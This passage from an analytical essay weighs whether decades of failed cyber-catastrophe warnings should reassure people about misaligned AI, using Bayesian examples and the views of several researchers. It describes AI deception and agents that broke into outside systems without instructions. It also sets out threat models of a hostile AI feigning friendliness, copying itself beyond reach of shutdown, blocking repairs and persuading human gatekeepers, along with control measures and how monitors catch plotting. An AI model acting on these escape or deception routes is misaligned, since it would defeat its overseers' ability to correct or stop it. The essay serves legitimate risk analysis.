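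Perlroth's insiders do badly on this test. She had been asking for long enough that at least four consecutive 24-month periods had passed. If they meant that a cataclysm was 90% likely within each period, the chance of four quiet periods in a row was one in 10,000. At 50% it was one in 16, and at 20% it was 41%. People who name a deadline without hedging usually mean a probability nearer the top of that range, so these forecasts failed repeatedly. The insiders are also anonymous, so we can't check whether they have since made predictions about AI.

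Panetta's "could" can't be scored this way because it doesn't state a probability. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When the intelligence official Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the attack didn't happen, a 20% forecast would leave trust in the forecaster at 45%, while an 80% forecast would cut it to 18%. A sceptic can read "could" as "will" and call the warning a failed prediction, while the warner can deny having made a prediction by saying it meant "might just possibly".

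The warnings from Mullen, Panetta and their colleagues also should not count as many separate failures, because these officials worked for the same government, read much of the same intelligence and probably repeated one another.

### Do the AI warnings resemble the old ones?

Defenders of the AI warnings reply that the usual comparisons with past panics are flawed. Victorian doctors worried that trains caused madness, and New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear badly hung electric cables, but neither group expected human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it might create a black hole, but physicists overwhelmingly told the public not to worry. In contrast, some of the most cited AI researchers are themselves warning about AI.

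The argument that failed warnings came from people without expertise works well against the panics over trains and particle colliders, but much less well against the warnings of cyber catastrophe. Panetta had run the CIA, Hayden had run the NSA, and Perlroth was asking insiders. The cyber warnings are therefore a better precedent for the sceptics than the older panics, because experts gave them and some were still badly wrong about timing.

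The defenders also say that people who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf seldom cite a specific failed prediction of catastrophe. They usually cite calls for regulation, or OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the full release of its language model GPT-2. OpenAI was worried about misuse such as automated disinformation, not extinction. People can call for precautions without predicting disaster, just as they can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Schneier, for example, signed the 2023 extinction statement and then wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

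Under this defence, a warning without a deadline can't fail, but it can't earn trust for whoever gave it either. Some AI researchers have been more specific. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within five to 20 years, so that forecast can't fail until 2043. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. If the true chance is 20% and the risk is spread evenly over that period, the chance of no extinction in the first two years was still more than 98%. If most of the risk comes later, that chance was even higher.

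The people who warned of cyber catastrophe and those who warn about AI are mostly different, so the first group's failures count against the second only if the two share a method or an incentive. They partly share a method. Intruders had already got into the control systems of some plants, and Panetta reasoned from what attackers could do to what might follow. His reasoning was weak on motive. The 2013 intelligence assessment came closer to the truth because it addressed why a state capable of such an attack would want to launch one.

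Someone who predicts catastrophe from an AI model's hacking skills alone makes the same leap. But the case for misalignment is largely an argument about motive, namely that developers may unintentionally build systems with harmful goals. That argument may be wrong, but the behaviour of Russia and China since 2012 can't show that it is.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. The Year 2000 repairs are the standard example, though people still disagree about how much the repairs prevented. If a forecaster says there is a 20% chance of disaster unless something changes, and something does change, the years without a disaster that follow don't test the forecast.

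Panetta's speech is a useful case because he asked for specific measures. He told Congress it had to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, but the Senate blocked the bill the following month. President Obama issued an executive order in 2013 that led to voluntary security standards, and in 2015 Congress protected companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about threats, which Panetta had also requested. The government thus did part of what he asked, late and mostly through voluntary measures, and no cyber Pearl Harbor followed. The measures may have helped, but it is hard to believe they alone prevented one. Someone who claims that a warning averted a disaster should be able to name the attack that a particular measure stopped or made too difficult.

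If governments impose strict controls on AI and the next decade passes without a catastrophe, the people who asked for the controls will say they worked, and sceptics will say the warnings were wrong. Forecasters could avoid some of that argument by publishing two probabilities of catastrophe now, one with the controls and one without.

### Discounting for motive

Panetta had reasons to stress the danger whether or not it was severe. He wanted a law passed, and his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity. The Cato Institute article cites the political scientist Micah Zenko, who noticed that this was less than 1% of the Pentagon's budget while Panetta was calling cyber the battlefield of the future. The speeches seem to have described a greater danger than the department believed in, though the budget may have just been slow to catch up.

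Lindsay is right that frightening claims can make an AI company's product sound powerful and justify rules that suit large firms. But with trillions of dollars at stake, AI companies also have a reason to play the danger down, because a government that took the risk of extinction seriously might stop them from building the next model. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. That doesn't make him right, but it is hard to explain his warnings as an attempt to sell AI.

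Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official who wants a bigger budget would warn of disaster 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it were not. The official's warning then favours serious danger by only about 1.1 to 1. If an expert with nothing to gain would warn 60% of the time when the danger was serious and 10% of the time when it was not, the expert's warning favours serious danger by 6 to 1. A listener who knows about the official's motive should therefore believe roughly what they believed before hearing the official's warning. The motive is not a reason to think the danger is smaller than they already thought.

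## What the record supports about misaligned AI

Someone who discounts every warning about AI because of the motive behind it still has to judge the danger itself. Two arguments from the cyber record bear on that danger, and they are easy to confuse. The robustness argument is that society has absorbed decades of attacks by intelligent adversaries, so it could absorb attacks by a hostile AI too. The tolerable-imperfection argument is that people got by without perfect computer security, so alignment doesn't have to be perfect either.

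If the robustness argument is sound, society would cope even if every advanced AI were hostile. The tolerable-imperfection argument is about the AI systems rather than the society around them. It rests on the assumption that developers can get most of these systems to do roughly what people want, and it concerns the flaws that remain. An objection can therefore refute one argument and hardly weaken the other.

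### Who holds which premises

The robustness argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligent adversaries have attacked the world's computers for decades.
2. Society absorbed those attacks without a civilizational catastrophe.
3. A misaligned AI would do its harm by similar means and meet the same obstacles.
4. It would not be so much more capable, numerous or determined that those obstacles would fail.
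5. So society could probably absorb an attack by a misaligned AI.

History supports the first two premises. The third and fourth are claims about AI, so they need evidence about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making this argument. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe earlier shocks to computer security, including the arrival of worms and of the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we have already absorbed the transition to such tools" and ask whether language models call for extraordinary government action.

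That passage is about people who misuse AI, not about AI systems with goals of their own. Premise 3 is close to the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that defences against misuse "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks". A reader could combine the two essays into the whole robustness argument, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't. They also say AI risk has "no useful reference class", so they would presumably object to using 38 years of cyber history as one.

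They also describe their essay as a picture of the median outcome. A median forecast can be right even when the tail risk is large. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the median outcome is a world without one.

The tolerable-imperfection argument is shorter:

1. Nobody has made computer security perfect, and many organisations do it badly.
2. Imperfect security has been tolerable, because most flaws did limited harm and people could repair them afterwards.
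3. The flaws in imperfectly aligned AI will also do limited harm and leave time for repairs.
4. So imperfect alignment will be tolerable.

Odlyzko's essay defends the first two premises. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, comes closer to the conclusion in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on Windows on Theory. He writes that "Like computer security, AI safety will not be solved by one magic insight", and expects it to need several layers of protection. He also writes that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and doesn't do what they want. His example of a badly misaligned individual is Kim Jong Un, who has dozens of nuclear bombs.

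But Barak's first point is that AI safety will not take care of itself. For high-stakes uses, he wants AI systems to follow their specifications as reliably as the job requires, and he says nobody yet knows how to achieve this. He takes a method of working from computer security, but he doesn't infer that alignment can be sloppy because security was.

### The best case for optimism

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A very capable AI that controls nothing can't do much damage. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that such an AI would find a way to gain power, so they focus on what goals it would have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

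The cyber record is useful evidence about misaligned AI. Many intruders have gained control of computers, but very few have used that control to cause lasting physical harm. Some of the things that stopped them don't depend on the intruder's intelligence. For example, a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of who is at the controls.

Engineers can add more protections that would help against a misaligned AI even if nobody had noticed that it was misaligned. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system that passes a set limit, and stock exchanges introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Designers can also make important actions reversible and have simple, reliable programs oversee more capable ones.

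Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to give AI systems more access gradually, as the systems prove reliable. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and the owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. People would then discover the worst misunderstandings while the systems could still do little damage.

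Barak adds that defenders don't have to stop every attempt if they can detect one in time. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that burglars stay away because of the alarm, not the lock. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI model needs to succeed only once if refusal is the sole defence, but has to avoid detection every time if someone is also monitoring the queries. If a plot takes 100 queries and a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, the plotter has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. The risk of detection would accumulate in the same way for an AI plotting for itself, unless it knew of a blind spot that hid every query.

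This case for optimism depends on work that people have yet to do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they recall when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. They still prefer investing in resilience to restricting access to models, which they think would gain a few months at most. That preference could be right even if the danger were high. Decades without a catastrophe can't show how well defences that nobody has built yet will work.

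### How a hostile AI could differ from a hacker

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overturn any calculation about what AI can't do. If that happens, premise 4 of the robustness argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. The cyber record provides no evidence about this disagreement, the largest between the two sides.

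Some of the group's other objections apply even to less extraordinary systems. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects you from every attacker except the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and nothing will save you from the Mossad. The group argues that ordinary computer security works because defenders can assume three things: they know which programs are on their side, no attacker will spend a state's resources on them in particular, and hackers can't overthrow the legal system that forbids hacking. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three assumptions. The group compares Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to using encrypted websites for protection against the Mossad, and describes its own as trying to "avoid having Mossad want to kill us in the first place".

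The joke about the Mossad concerns one person with a laptop, but whole countries face adversaries like that all the time. Iran survived Stuxnet, and the United States has kept functioning with foreign spies inside some of its infrastructure networks. This gives the robustness argument only limited support, because those attackers were states that feared retaliation. An AI would have no cities to retaliate against, but it would have to worry about people switching off its data centres, at least until it had copied itself somewhere they couldn't reach.

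#### Already inside

Unlike a hacker, an AI system that reads a company's email, writes its software and approves its payments doesn't have to break in, because the company has already given it access. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks espionage is a better model than ordinary security. The CIA, for example, has to worry that an employee is working for Russia, however good its computer security is.

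Least privilege would limit what such an AI could do, but companies also gain from giving it more access. The group believes the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a doctor who asks for a second opinion hasn't handed over control. That answer wouldn't cover the agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 without instructions to do so. They had enough access to start an attack, though none came near a catastrophe.

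#### Many copies, one flaw

Companies can run thousands of copies of the same model, and the copies may share a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations each rely on an AI agent that has a 1% chance of turning against its operator in any year.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run one AI agent, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of turning against its organisation. If the agents are unrelated, about ten will turn each year. The other 990 organisations can help repair the damage, and after a decade engineers will have about 100 cases to learn from. If the agents are all copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 turn together. The average is still ten a year, but there is about a 90% chance that the first decade passes without an incident, and people would probably take that as proof that the agents are safe.

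Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and some would probably misbehave before others. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on one model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the worm era, and cite this risk as a reason to have many competing models. They also concede that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and that a large enough company with poor safety practices "might take down civilization with it". Their remedy is to prevent such concentration from arising.

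Variety among AI models helps only if they fail for different reasons. The AI Futures Project fears that alignment is hard enough for every developer to get it wrong, which would leave both attackers and defenders with misaligned AI systems. In its scenario, China and the United States each rely on an AI for protection from the other, and the two systems make a deal. The group accepts that defence might be possible if only some AI systems were misaligned. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, one participant had this milder case in mind, with many aligned systems and a small misaligned fraction. Another replied to Barak that his case for survival "is missing a lot".

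#### No use for the victims

Criminals need victims who can pay, and states need a world that still functions well enough for them to benefit from what they win. A misaligned AI might not need either. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes the resources people live on to make more of them.

Even a hostile AI would depend at first on people to run power stations and build computer chips, so it would have a selfish reason to keep society going until it could manage without them. During that time, a patient hostile AI would behave just as a friendly one does, so its good behaviour would not be evidence that it was friendly. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, which nobody can do with a human spy, and better AI will also be better at catching deception. Leading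 models have already deceived people in small ways, which is worrying, but developers have caught some of them doing it.

#### Nobody left to do the repairs

After every major cyber incident, the people doing the repairs were still in charge. They could disconnect a network, wipe the machines and decide when the emergency was over. A hostile AI that kept control of communications or electricity could continue to interfere with repairs. If it gained lasting control, people would not get another chance to apply what they had learned.

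Adaptation also takes time. Barak notes that airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He doesn't think we will have 50 years to adapt to AI. In 1996, computer security researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. Society could tolerate such slow repairs because no single flaw was fatal to it. The AI Futures Project wants to be prepared for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

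Even so, the group agrees that controls like those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable while AI is close to human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system provides some of the time that lets humanity survive. So the two sides want many of the same defences and disagree mainly about how long those defences would work.

### Is security a good guide to alignment at all?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks computer security is a poor analogy for AI. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity and wants developers to adopt a "security mindset", the habit of assuming that an adversary will find any flaw. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* quotes Pope's examples of how the two fields differ, though the post's author no longer endorses that version of it. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model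 with little loss of performance, or join parts of different models without retraining. They can also double a model's size, usually without problems. Similar changes to an encryption protocol would probably ruin it.

Pope's more important point is that the process of training an AI isn't an adversary of its developers. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study the other 1% and soon use nothing else. But if an alignment method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, noticing the failures doesn't make them more common. Pope therefore regards such a method as very close to a full solution.

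A critic replied that the trained AI might be an adversary even though the training process isn't, so developers need a security mindset when they choose what to train it for. Pope agreed that anyone who had already created a misaligned AI would be in an adversarial position. But he thinks developers should aim to avoid creating one, and that this work is not adversarial.

If Pope is right, pessimists can't cite the holes in software as evidence that alignment will fail, because training has no attackers looking for holes. Optimists also can't cite security's record as evidence that alignment will turn out well enough, because the two fields fail in different ways and for different reasons. This weakens the tolerable-imperfection argument most. The robustness argument is less affected because it starts from an AI that is already hostile, which is the one situation in which Pope accepts the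 comparison.

He also points out that security experts can easily check whether someone has broken a system, whereas alignment researchers often can't tell whether a supposed failure is real. This, too, counts against the tolerable-imperfection argument, since people put up with insecure software partly because they eventually learn from successful attacks what to fix.

Whether 99% is good enough depends on how many chances there are to fail and how bad one failure would be. If developers independently train ten powerful models, each with a 1% chance of ending up hostile, there is a 10% chance that at least one does. With 100 models, the chance is 63%. Those odds are tolerable only if society can contain a hostile AI. So unless alignment is almost perfect, the tolerable-imperfection argument depends on the robustness argument.

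### How much the clean record should move an estimate

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how evidence about cyber risk can carry over to AI. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of being robust to digital adversaries, human or artificial, and a 50% chance of being fragile. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 5% if the world is robust and 15% if it is fragile, or 10% overall. Suppose also that civilizational cyber catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.1% per year in a robust world and 1% per year in a fragile one.

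1. The chance of 38 years without a cyber catastrophe is 96% in the robust world and 68% in the fragile one.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the world is fragile falls from 50% to 68/(68 + 96), or about 42%.
3. The probability of an AI catastrophe becomes 5% plus 42% of the ten-point difference between the two worlds, or about 9.2%.

The clean record has lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point.

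Now suppose that a fragile world would have had a cyber catastrophe about once a decade, at a rate of 10% a year. Its chance of getting through 38 years without one would have been 2.2%. The probability that the world is fragile then falls to 2.3%, and the probability of an AI catastrophe falls to about 5.2%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the pessimistic hypothesis now predicts several past disasters instead of a fairly quiet past.

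The update also depends on how closely the two risks are linked. In the table, the AI risk always starts at 10%, but the gap between robust and fragile worlds varies.

| AI risk in a robust world | AI risk in a fragile world | After the clean record, if fragile meant 1% a year | After the clean record, if fragile meant 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 11% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
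| 5% | 15% | 9.2% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 19% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

In the top row, the chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on how well society withstands digital attack, perhaps because the catastrophe would come through a biological weapon or through people willingly handing over control. The cyber record then has no effect on the estimate. In the bottom row, the two risks are tightly linked, so the record can lower the estimate a great deal. But it cannot lower it below the risk in a world that withstands digital attack well, and that risk has to be estimated from other evidence.

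An optimist who wants a large update therefore has to argue both that a fragile world would have had a catastrophe by now and that AI would attack the same weak points. Growth in exposure can weaken the first claim. If the 38-year record is worth only ten years at today's exposure, the AI risk in the 5% and 15% example falls to 9.8% or 7.7%, depending on the rate of catastrophes in a fragile world. If all 38 years count fully, it falls to 9.2% or 5.2%.

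Restraint among attackers weakens the update further. Suppose that in half of the fragile worlds attackers keep trying, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year. In the other half, society is just as fragile but capable attackers hold back, so the chance is 0.1% a year. The AI risk is 15% in both halves, since an AI might not share the attackers' reasons for holding back. After 38 years without a catastrophe, the overall AI risk is 8.4%, compared with 5.2% when every fragile world was under constant attack. It is higher because the record can't rule out fragile worlds where attackers hold back.

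Avoiding a cyber catastrophe could even have left society more exposed to misaligned AI. A catastrophe in 2005 might have led society to keep paper records and manual controls that it may instead have discarded. I would not put much weight on this, but it is a reason not to assume that the lack of past cyber catastrophes is reassuring about AI.

### What the pessimists actually predicted

Pessimists about AI differ in what they should have expected from cyber history. Anyone who thought that any clever adversary could bring down a modern society, and expected hackers to do it within a couple of years, was badly wrong and should now worry less about AI as well. The record counts against that view as it does against the 10% hypothesis. Someone who fears AI because it may surpass every human attacker had no reason to expect a catastrophe before such AI existed. The quiet years were about as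 likely on that view as on the optimists', so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

This reasoning can look evasive, since the past can't count against a theory that predicted nothing about it. The AI Futures Project defends it with an example from March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" doubted the very bad scenarios because the world rarely changes that quickly, even if they couldn't say what would prevent them. Base rates are a sensible place to start, but by then there was direct evidence about the virus. The group similarly argues that one nuclear conflict in 80 years gives a base rate, but no sensible forecaster would stick to it if Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear attack on live television.

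The group also chose the Covid example after the growthers had turned out to be right. It anticipates this objection by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, and says it asks only that people use the best evidence they have and not treat uncertainty as proof of safety. That is reasonable, but the pessimists still need direct evidence about AI as strong as the rising case counts were about the virus.

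Both sides have made predictions that can be tested. The AI Futures Project forecasts self-improving AI within two to ten years, which could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters particularly for the robustness argument, because many of the obstacles that stopped hackers were people, and a persuasive enough AI could get them to let it through. Experiments on these questions test premise 4 directly, while another decade without a catastrophe caused by human hackers would barely test it.
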